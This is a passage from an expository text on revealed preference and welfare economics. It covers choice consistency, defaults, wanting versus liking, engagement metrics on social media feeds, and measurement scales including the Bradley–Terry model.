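Vredenburgh's unificationist reply avoids these problems because it doesn't need causes. However, a pattern in past choices may not tell us what happens when something changes. Suppose Maya drinks coffee on every day we observe, but would switch to tea before an important meeting to stay calm. "Coffee above tea" fits the whole record but wrongly predicts her choice on the first day with an important meeting. Someone who defines preferences by hypothetical choices can say that the switch to tea was part of her pattern all along. But nobody has observed a hypothetical choice, so an analyst on either side has to infer something missing from the record.

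### The last apple

Even when people have no false beliefs, the description of their options can make them look irrational. The standard example comes from Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. A guest at dinner can take fruit from a basket:

| In the basket | Her options | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| One apple | nothing, apple A | nothing |
| Two apples | nothing, apple A, apple B | apple A |

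A guest takes nothing when apple A is the last one left, but takes apple A when there is another apple too. Both options were open to her each time, so her choices violate the weak axiom and most other standard consistency conditions, as Bossert and Suzumura (2008) note in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. But she is only being polite, since taking the last apple would be rude. Sen concluded that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused". We can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

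R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had published a similar case in 1957. A diner orders fish from a menu of fish and steak. When the waiter mentions that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs, the diner switches to steak. He reasons that only good restaurants serve frog's legs, and that a bad one would ruin a steak. Suppose he gives good steak 10 points, fish 6 and bad steak 0, and at first thinks the kitchen is as likely to be bad as good. Steak is then worth 5 points on average, so he orders fish. If hearing about the frog's legs makes him 90% sure the kitchen is good, steak is worth 9 points on average and he should switch.

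*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) distinguishes the diner's case from the guest's. The diner cares about the quality of the steak, which we can describe without mentioning the menu. The menu only gives him information, so if he already knew the kitchen well, he would presumably stop switching. The guest cares about whether an apple is the last one, which depends on what else is in the basket, and more information would not change her choice.

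Both of them look inconsistent because our descriptions, "an apple" and "steak", are too coarse. Finer descriptions fix this. The guest turned down "the last apple" and accepted "one of two apples", which are different things, so she did not contradict herself. But the same fix works for any behaviour. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the description of each option includes the whole menu. No option then appears on more than one menu, so no two choices can conflict. Ana would also pass, because "two apples and a pear at the first trip's prices" would no longer be the bundle she bought on the second trip. Her efficiency index would rise from 0.8 to 1, and a shopper who picks at random would also score 1. Such descriptions are useless for prediction too, because every option tomorrow will be one that the person has never faced.

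### How fine should a description be?

Bossert and Suzumura keep the coarse descriptions of the options, but remove whatever a social norm forbids before testing the choices made from what remains. When the basket holds one apple, the norm forbids taking it, so the guest can only take nothing. When it holds two, the norm allows every option and she takes an apple. Both choices fit a ranking of apples above nothing. Observed choices can still contradict the theory, because it requires the same choice from any two menus that leave the same permitted options.

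This approach wrongly assumes that people never break the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. He might take the last mango at a party, although he would politely leave the last pear. He weighs rudeness against the taste of the fruit, so removing the mango from his menu would misrepresent his behaviour.

Their own solution is for the analyst to state which differences between menus matter to the person. For the dinner guest, we might treat an apple from a basket of two as the same option as an apple from a basket of ten, and only the last apple as different. If she then takes an apple from a basket of two but refuses one from a basket of three, her choices count as inconsistent again. The mango lover is not a problem, because being the last of its kind is now a feature of the fruit.

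This seems the best of the proposals, but it depends on knowing what the guest cares about. An analyst who had never heard of table manners would have no reason to treat the last apple separately. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept this and take it to confirm Sen's point. When someone fails a consistency test, either her choices are incoherent or the description leaves out something that matters to her, and we can't tell which from her choices alone.

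An analyst could use Thoma's rule of including every feature that changes a person's choices to explain away almost any inconsistency in past choices, because two occasions always differ in some way. The rule might seem to avoid questions about motives, but the analyst still needs to commit to a list of features before testing it on new choices. If politeness explains why the guest left the last apple, she should also leave the last pear, and she should happily eat the last apple at home.

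### When choices conflict

Sometimes it seems wrong to explain away an inconsistency by describing the options more finely. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students received a coffee mug and then stated whether they would sell it at various prices. Others chose between a mug and the same amounts of money. The median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers, although both groups could leave with the same things. It is hard to believe that owning a mug is a good reason to value it $4 higher, even though we could call a mug you own and a mug you could take different goods.

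*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a framework for a planner who must decide on someone's behalf and wants to respect that person's choices, even when those choices conflict. It splits each choice situation into the available objects and an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the planner treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. Typical examples are which option is the default, how the options are presented, and when the person chooses.

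Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating ancillary conditions from features of the objects by asking what would change if the planner made the decision instead. A car's colour belongs to the car because it stays the same whoever picks it, while the time of choosing is an ancillary condition because "chosen by me on Tuesday" stops being true once somebody else chooses. They accept that analysts will sometimes classify the same feature of a choice differently.

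They then rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. Suppose one student had both of the median valuations for the mug. Offered $8, she takes the money whether she is selling or choosing, so $8 ranks above the mug. Offered $2, she keeps the mug as a seller and takes it as a chooser, so the mug ranks above $2. Offered $5, she keeps the mug as a seller but takes the money as a chooser, so the framework does not rank the mug against $5.

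The resulting ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it can't be circular. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x, and a person was offered all three. She couldn't choose y with x available, z with y available, or x with z available, so she would have nothing to choose. This contradicts the framework's assumption that people choose something from every menu.

An analyst who wants to fill the gaps can exclude some choices as a poor guide to welfare. The following example is invented, but it borrows from a study in which Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to pick a snack for delivery a week later. For a given delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they made the choice in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Leo's choices for next Tuesday at four o'clock look like this:

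| When Leo chooses | Apple or chocolate | Apple or crackers | Chocolate or crackers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After lunch | apple | apple | chocolate | apple |
| Late afternoon | chocolate | apple | chocolate | chocolate |

Leo never picks crackers when he could have something else, so apples and chocolate both rank above them. He picks apples over chocolate after lunch and chocolate over apples in the late afternoon, so neither ranks above the other. If we exclude the late-afternoon choices on the grounds that hunger distorted them, the order is apples, chocolate, crackers. If we instead exclude the after-lunch choices on the grounds that someone who has just eaten forgets how good chocolate tastes later in the afternoon, the order is chocolate, apples, crackers. Each order fits all the remaining choices. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar reversal, in which a person's choice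 depends on how far ahead he makes it, and write that "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

### Is there a true preference to find?

Excluding choices makes most sense if Leo has a settled preference that hunger, or the lack of it, obscures. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that people generally have such preferences. They argue that much of behavioural economics models people as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Distraction, miscalculation and temptation come from the shell, and the economist tries to work out what the agent would have chosen without them.

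Their main argument uses a cafeteria in which Joe takes either cake or fruit, whichever is nearer the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not determine which he should choose. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whatever is in front, he makes no mistake in reasoning by taking it. His choices could then depend on the layout just as Joe's do, and there would be no hidden preference for the cafeteria manager to uncover.

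Some economists might reply that psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, and that the slow kind could serve as the inner agent. Infante and colleagues answer that slow thinking probably evolved to support the fast kind. We have no particular reason to expect it to produce a complete and stable set of preferences on its own.

They do accept that some choices are plain mistakes. Households sometimes pay more than they need to for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less, so we know which tariff is better for them without studying their psychology. We have no comparable basis for deciding whether $3.12 or $7.12 is the right value for a mug.

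The inner-agent objection applies to only part of Bernheim and Rangel's approach. They say explicitly that they define welfare by choices and make no claim about underlying objectives, and their basic ranking does not need an inner agent. But an analyst who excludes choices because the person's reasoning was impaired needs some idea of what unimpaired reasoning would have produced.

### Doing nothing about a pension

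Defaults show how much can depend on what counts as a choice. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that in April 1998 began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, at 3% of their pay, unless they opted out. Before then, employees had to sign up. When Madrian and Shea looked at the records, 86% of those hired in the first year of the new rule were in the plan, compared with only 49% of those hired the year before, even though the earlier group had worked there longer.

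If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 37 in every 100 employees would join under one rule and stay out under the other. Many of them would have done nothing either way, and the company would record this as saving for retirement under one rule and as declining to save under the other. Some may have been happy with the default or taken it as advice from their employer. Others may have meant to fill in a form but never did. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the dog clip that started by itself and played to the end.

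In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, the default is an ancillary condition, and the choices of these 37 employees give no ranking between saving and not saving. An analyst who excludes choices made under automatic enrolment, because people may not have noticed it, will conclude that 49% of employees want to be in the plan. One who excludes choices made under the old rule, because people put off paperwork, will conclude that 86% do. Infante and colleagues would add that some employees may have had no view on joining the plan.

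Madrian and Shea also found that many automatically enrolled employees kept both the 3% contribution and the default investment, a low-risk money market fund. Few earlier employees had picked that combination. Treating the accounts as a record of tastes would imply an implausibly sudden change in the preferences of the people the company hired. Requiring every employee to tick yes or no would at least separate agreement from inaction, although a compulsory form is an ancillary condition too.

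### Leaving a platform alone or together

Leaving a social media platform can mean leaving alone or leaving along with everyone else. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks, with real money at stake. Participants wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed on the platform. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have other students leave TikTok along with them, and $10 in the case of Instagram.

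If we describe the options only as "using TikTok" and "not using TikTok", the students seem to value the same app at plus $59 and minus $28. This time a finer description is clearly right. Missing what all your friends are watching is different from spending a month in which nobody is watching, and it remains different if a planner makes the decision. So by Bernheim and Rangel's test, what other people do is part of the option. Many of these students resemble Tony, who would have paid for the Christmas fair if his neighbours had joined in.

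The amounts are averages from students, about a situation few of them had experienced, so the exact figures may not apply to other users. But the gap of $87 for TikTok is large, and usage data could not have revealed it. A student who opens the app every day shows at most that she prefers being on it to being the only one who isn't. She can't make everyone else leave, so her usage data never includes a choice between using the app and a month in which nobody uses it.

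## Choosing, wanting, liking and valuing

Even if we know that the student would rather be on TikTok than be the only one of her friends who isn't, we don't know what kind of state this preference is. She may open the app out of habit whenever she has a free minute, or feel a pull towards it each time her phone buzzes. She may enjoy the videos. She may also think afterwards that they were worth the time.

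Choosing, wanting, liking and valuing involve four different latent states, and a tap on TikTok's icon can indicate any of them. A *disposition to choose* is a tendency to pick one option over another in given circumstances, which is all that "preference" means on the identity thesis. An *urge* is a momentary pull towards something. *Felt pleasure* is how good an experience feels while it lasts. A *considered value* is what a person judges, on reflection, to be worth having or doing. The four usually occur together, so in everyday speech "she likes TikTok" covers them all, but experimenters have changed some of them without changing others.

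### The longer trial

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish an outcome's *decision utility*, the weight it has in someone's choices, from its *experienced utility*, the pleasure or pain it brings. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out his toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. The functions that economists construct from purchases with Afriat's theorem measure only decision utility.

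People with normal memories can show a similar gap. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues paid 32 male students to put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds, while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied between students.

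The students then chose which trial to repeat. The long trial had all the pain of the short one plus another half minute of discomfort, so anyone trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short one. Yet 22 of the 32 chose the long one, as did 24 of 37 people in a second version of the experiment. The students had also reported their discomfort during each trial by turning a dial. Among the 21 whose reported discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

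Kahneman and colleagues explain this by a pattern they had also found with film clips and medical procedures. People judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose someone rates their pain every five minutes, giving 2, 5 and 8 in one episode and 2, 5, 8 and 4 in another. The longer episode has more total pain, 19 against 15, but the average of its worst and last moments is lower, 6 against 8, so people remember it as less painful.

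Loewenstein and Ariely (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, point out that choosing the longer of two painful episodes does not prove that people ignore duration. Someone might add up all the pain ratings and then add the last change in them, because he cares whether things are getting better or worse. He would score the shorter episode at 15 + 3 = 18 and the longer one at 19 − 4 = 15, so he would choose the longer one even though he had counted every rating.

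On either explanation, the choice is a poor guide to the total amount of pain. Kahneman and colleagues call it a mistake, because they doubt that these students would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if someone had offered them a towel. Consistency tests would not catch this mistake, because a student who always picks the long trial over the short one never contradicts himself. The experimenters had also replaced two students who gave different answers to two versions of the question.

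This does not make experienced utility the right standard for every choice. A runner may hate most of a marathon and still be right to think it was worth running. *Back to Bentham?* accepts this and applies its analysis only where a "separate value judgment" has made pleasure and pain a relevant standard. That judgement is easy to make about cold water, because little else about the experience matters.

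### Wanting without liking

The students chose badly because they relied on their memories. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has studied a different gap, between how hard an animal will work for a reward and how much it enjoys it. He writes "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because he means brain processes that need not be conscious.

A rat's facial reactions give some evidence of what it enjoys. It licks its lips when an experimenter drips sugar water into its mouth, and gapes and shakes its head when the liquid is bitter. Newborn babies react in much the same way. Berridge uses these reactions as an indicator of "liking". The rat doesn't have to work for the liquid, so its willingness to make an effort can't affect the result. For "wanting", researchers measure how much an animal eats, how fast it runs towards food or how often it presses a lever for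 it.

The two indicators respond differently to changes in the brain, especially to changes in dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to send signals:

| Intervention | Eating or effort | "Liking" reactions to sweet tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying nearly all the dopamine supply to rats' reward areas | Rats stop eating | No change |
| Breeding mice with a mutation that raises dopamine | Mice run to sweet food more eagerly | No increase |
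| Injecting an opioid drug into a small "hotspot" in a rat's nucleus accumbens, one of these reward areas | Rats eat more | Large increase |
| Injecting the same drug into nearby parts of the nucleus accumbens | Rats eat more | No increase |

The rats without dopamine would have starved if researchers had not fed them through a tube, yet they licked their lips at sugar as much as ever. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste that researchers had paired with illness, so their "liking" could still change even though they no longer sought food.

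One objection is that the reactions may be mere reflexes, since rats show them even after surgeons have disconnected most of the forebrain. Berridge replies that in an intact rat they depend on more than the taste. For example, a hungry rat reacts more positively to sugar than a full one. That makes the reactions reasonable evidence of how rewarding the taste is, though they can't show whether a rat consciously feels pleasure.

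Adults can hide or fake their expressions, so research on humans relies mostly on what people report. In 1997 Lisa Brauer and Harriet de Wit gave volunteers amphetamine together with a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, and they still felt the euphoria. Some people with Parkinson's disease start to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine. Both findings fit Berridge's account. A 2019 study by Laura Ferreri and colleagues fits it less well, because participants reported more pleasure from music after taking a drug that raises dopamine and less after taking one that blocks it. So it seems likely that wanting and liking can occur separately in humans too, but less certain that dopamine affects only wanting.

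These experiments show that effort is weak evidence of enjoyment. If the student reaches for her phone twenty times an hour, we can infer a strong urge to look at it, but she may enjoy what she finds no more than someone who looks twice a day. None of the experiments involved a video feed, however, and they don't show that a feed affects the brain the way the mutation affected the mice.

### Two selves watching one feed

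A guest at a party finishes a bowl of crisps. She may love crisps and want more, or she may hope the host will move the bowl. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of online platforms. In the model, the platform's operators want users to be happy but can observe only how long each user stays.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability *p*, the user automatically goes on to the next video. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

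The reflective self gets an average value of *v* from each video until she has had enough. After each one, she still wants more with probability *q*, so on average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos. Each video also costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her but still cost W each, and she can leave only when a video fails to grip her impulsive self. The chance of at least one unwanted video is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p). Therefore, on average,

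session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self foresees all this, and does not open the app if the net value would be negative.

Some invented numbers show how more consumption can mean less value. Let W be 1 and v be 1.5, so that each video she wants is worth 0.5 more than the time it takes. She starts with q at 0.9 and p at 0. The platform can then change its videos in one of two ways:

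| | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More gripping videos (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Videos that interest her for longer (q ≈ 0.93) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 10 videos to 14, so a platform that measures only session length would count them as equally successful. But one destroys most of the value she gets from the app, while the other adds to it. If the platform raised p to 0.9, she would face nine unwanted videos. She would lose 9 from them, more than the 5 she gains from the others, so she would stop opening the app. In the data, her sessions would keep getting longer until she suddenly quit.

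Gripping videos may also be better videos. Suppose that every 0.1 added to p adds 0.1 to v. The net value then peaks at 9.7, when p is about 0.68 and a session lasts about 12 videos. Up to that point, longer sessions mean a happier user. But a platform that maximised session length would keep raising p until she watched about 24 videos and got no net value from them.

Session length can also mislead when the impulsive self is not involved. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos when one short one would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the longest sessions can fail to be the best only if the videos are more gripping, or if they keep the user interested for longer but are worth less each.

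To tell the two 14-video sessions apart, a platform has to observe something else. It could ask the user how many videos she had meant to watch, which would be about 10 in one case and 14 in the other. It could also survey her satisfaction before and after the change. Comparing her long sessions with her short ones would be less reliable. Even with p at 0.8, the formulas imply that a 20-video session is worth about 1.1 to her on average and a 10-video session about −0.3, because her sessions run long mostly when she is interested.

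Some behaviour is informative too. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the videos have probably become more gripping rather than more valuable. A platform can also interrupt the feed with a suggested break, so that users who still want to watch carry on and those who were only hooked get a chance to leave. Another option is to switch on autoplay and see which videos' viewing rises most. If viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, gossip probably appeals more to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that these inferences depend on assumptions about how breaks and autoplay affect people, and that the data alone can't supply those assumptions.

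*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* provides some experimental evidence for the split between the two selves. It compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the content that matched their actual preferences, and they enjoyed it more. But they felt that the ideal recommendations had made better use of their time, and they were willing to pay more for that service and more inclined to use it again. Enjoyment and considered value therefore favoured different recommendations, as did the choice of what to watch now and the choice of whether to come back.

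### Asking users about their own feeds

Two audits have compared what Twitter, now called X, shows its users with what those users say they want or value. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023, who installed a browser extension. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

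The engagement-ranked and chronological feeds both depend on whom a person follows, so comparing their tweets helps to isolate the effect of the ranking. Milli and colleagues report that tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users also felt worse about the other side after reading them (by 0.17).

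Participants said they wanted the tweets picked by Twitter's engagement ranking slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so time spent, if treated as a revealed preference, conflicts with participants' stated preferences about political tweets.

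Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The reader also saw fewer tweets from people on the other side, so ranking by stated preference may narrow people's exposure to opposing views. A real platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, perhaps including some polite ones from opponents. Even with these 20, breaking ties in stated preference in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without narrowing the feed in this way.

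The other audit asked people about their values in general instead of about particular tweets. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which an algorithm selects. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed. Epstein and colleagues used these labels to estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

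They compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the values in the feeds, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts, so people tend to follow accounts that express their own values. It was −0.15 for the values the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

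Epstein and colleagues suspect that angry replies are part of the explanation. People mostly liked and reposted posts that expressed their own values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the average correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, which fits the idea that people often reply to argue. Replies made up 6.8% of likes, reposts and replies combined, but in code that the company published in 2023, a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that rate, if reposts counted the same as likes, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total weight. A user who argues with a post she hates could then be shown more posts like it, and arguing with those could bring her still more.

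The audit did not test this loop directly. Its records of what participants did cover only 961 acts by 149 people, so the figures for replies probably rest on a few dozen replies. Some support has since come from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that predicting replies had been the largest cause of users seeing infuriating posts. According to Bier, X then gave much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, which cut infuriating posts by a factor of about ten.

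Platforms could also rank posts by users' stated values. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a tool that does this, and its rankings had almost nothing in common with the original order. In blind comparisons, users could tell which version of their feed reflected their values, but this became harder as they combined more values. A statistical model can give weight to both behaviour and stated values, so a platform doesn't have to choose between them.

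### Can we trust the considered answer?

When what people say on reflection conflicts with what they do, the statement can be the one that is wrong. After the cold-water trials, the students on average said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although it contained all the discomfort of the short one and more. Six of the 32 thought it had been shorter. Survey answers can also change with the wording of the question or from one month to the next.

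People sometimes accurately answer a different question from the one the researcher had in mind. Loewenstein and Ariely imagine a colleague who asks how you would rate your recent trip to the Grand Canyon. If you spent one spectacular day there, you should say it was wonderful, because your colleague wants to know whether the place is worth visiting, and marking the trip down for being short would mislead them. People who ignore duration when they rate an experience may be following the same convention. In Loewenstein and Ariely's experiments, people paid more attention to duration when the task relied less on such conventions.

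The mismatch on X can also be interpreted in more than one way. Someone who values kindness may reply to a cruel post for that reason, and may later think the argument was worth having. Her reply would still count as misaligned with her values because the post expressed different ones. The audit therefore shows a gap between the values people state and those expressed in the posts they reply to, but it does not show that people would rather have missed those posts.

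Reflection can introduce biases of its own. Participants in the Twitter audit were not acting on reflex when they asked for fewer tweets from the other political side, and Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own side may be partly deliberate. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, but they assume this rather than argue for it. Infante and colleagues' doubts about an inner rational agent also apply here, since a user who thinks hard about how much of her evening to spend on TikTok may find she has no settled view.

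Even a settled view can be a worse guide than an impulse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn sincerely believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and he thinks badly of himself when he can't do it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used this case in 1974 to argue that we should sometimes revise our principles in light of our sympathies. An observer would have learned more about how much Huck cared for Jim by watching him than by asking what he valued, because he would have answered with the principles he had grown up with.

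People can also reach different answers when they reflect at different times. *Back to Bentham?* describes an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a random half of them, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination was over. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than what came before, and the patients who had it remembered the whole procedure as less bad. Kahneman and colleagues had already asked whether doctors should be allowed to do this. They expected few patients to agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory. But patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one, as the students did with the cold water. Both answers would come from reflection, and Kahneman and colleagues doubted there was a simple way to decide which should count.

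## What the numbers mean

When we compare the total pain of two episodes, 19 for one and 15 for the other, we assume that a rise from 2 to 5 is as large as a rise from 5 to 8. That assumption may be wrong, because the patient may have told us only that 8 hurts more than 5, and 5 more than 2. Star ratings, satisfaction scores and utilities raise the same problem. We can add and average them only if equal differences between the numbers represent equal differences in what they measure.

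The usual account of when numbers mean something is the *representational theory of measurement*. The philosopher Patrick Suppes and several psychologists developed it in the second half of the twentieth century. On this theory, measuring means assigning numbers to things so that relations between the numbers match relations we have observed between the things.

### Numbers that stand for an order

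Vessonen's *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* gives the example of Maya, who prefers lemon cake to strawberry and strawberry to chocolate. The scores 3, 2 and 1, in that order, represent her preferences because the cakes she likes more have higher scores. The scores −1, 100 and 50 do not, because they give lemon the lowest score.

The theory relies on two kinds of theorem. A *representation theorem* gives the conditions Maya's preferences must meet for suitable numbers to exist. For a finite list of cakes, she must be able to compare any two. Also, if she likes cake A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she must like A at least as much as C. A *uniqueness theorem* specifies how we can change the numbers and still represent her preferences. Here, any change that keeps their order works, so 100, 2 and 1 represent Maya's preferences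 just as well as 3, 2 and 1.

*Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) gives a simple scoring rule that shows where the gaps between such scores come from. The first cake scores 1. If the next one is better, we add a half, and if it is worse, we halve the score. A cake that falls between two others gets their average. If we ask Maya about lemon, then strawberry, then chocolate, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the gap between lemon and strawberry is twice the gap between strawberry and chocolate. If we ask about lemon, then chocolate, then strawberry, chocolate scores 0.5 and strawberry 0.75, so the two gaps are equal. Maya's tastes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the order of our questions.

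Scores like these form an *ordinal scale*. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes they can undergo without losing information:

| Scale | What the numbers represent | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keep the order | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
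| Ratio | All of these, and ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Length in metres |

An *interval scale* lets us compare differences. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and the steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because the zero point is arbitrary.

Averages need at least an interval scale. Suppose we want to know whether Maya would be better off with strawberry cake, her second choice, on both days of a weekend, or with lemon on one day and chocolate on the other. If we score her first, second and third choices 3, 2 and 1, both plans average 2. With scores of 100, 2 and 1, the mixed plan has the higher average, 50.5 to 2. With 3, 2.9 and 1, it has the lower one, 2 to 2.9. All three sets of scores fit her ranking equally well, so we can't tell from the ranking alone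 which plan is better for her.

Average star ratings have the same weakness. Suppose three customers give one café 5, 5 and 1 stars, and three others give a second café 4, 4 and 4. The second café has the higher average, 4 against about 3.7. If we write the top grade as 10 instead of 5, which keeps the order of the grades, the first café has the higher average, 7 against 4. Customers see the numbers and may try to space their opinions evenly, but we would need evidence that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes the same point about surveys that ask how strongly people agree with a statement from 1 to 7. We have no reason in advance to think that going from 5 to 6 is the same increase in agreement as going from 6 to 7.

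A café with ratings of 5, 4 and 4 beats one with 4, 4 and 3 under any relabelling that keeps the ratings in order, because its best, middle and worst ratings are each at least as high. When each of two cafés has the higher rating in at least one of these positions, the result depends on the spacing between the numbers. Spacing matters in research too. Larroulet Philippi points out in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that researchers routinely average happiness and depression scores to judge whether social policies and antidepressants work.

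### Distances from inconsistent choices

Afriat's theorem gave us only an ordinal utility function for Ben, whose fruit purchases were consistent. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) showed how to get distances between options from inconsistent choices.

One of Thurstone's examples is handwriting. A judge who compares the same two samples many times won't always pick the same one, so a sample's apparent quality must vary from one occasion to the next. Thurstone gave each sample a fixed position on a scale and let its apparent quality vary around that position in a bell curve. The closer together two samples are, the more often this variation reverses their order, so we can estimate the distance between them from how often reversals happen.

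Economists call this kind of model a *random utility model*. A person has a fixed score for each option, adds random noise to each score, and picks the option with the highest total. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version with a simpler formula, which developers now commonly use to fit reward models for chatbots:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

s_A and s_B are the scores of options A and B. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, exp(−(s_A − s_B)) equals 1/3, so the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. In general, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B, which here are three to one.

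Unlike a ranking alone, these gaps can be added together to predict how often someone will choose one option over another, and that prediction can be wrong. Suppose the same person also chooses B over C 75% of the time. The gap between A and C should then be 2.20, which means odds of nine to one, so she should choose A over C 90% of the time. Thurstone's bell curve gives 91%. If she chooses A over C only 75% of the time, the gaps don't add up and the model is wrong about her.

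Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius. The noise sets the unit, which works only if the noise is the same size for every option. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example with three samples of handwriting. People find B harder to judge than A, and C harder than B, and the spread of opinion grows by half each time. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, but the gap between B and C on the scale is one and a half times the gap between A and B. An analyst who assumed equal noise would report equal gaps. Thurstone described the scale as "at best an artificial construct".

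### The tin that costs a cent less

The gap between two options in the Bradley–Terry formula reflects how consistently a person chooses one over the other, which can differ from how much she cares about the choice. Choosing A over B 99% of the time means a gap of 4.6, 99.9% means 6.9, and no finite gap corresponds to 100%. Suppose a shopper always takes the cheaper of two identical tins of tomatoes, although the difference is one cent and she hardly cares about it. Suppose she would also take the better of two job offers 75% of the time if she could face the decision repeatedly. The formula gives the jobs a gap of 1.10 and the tins an infinite one.

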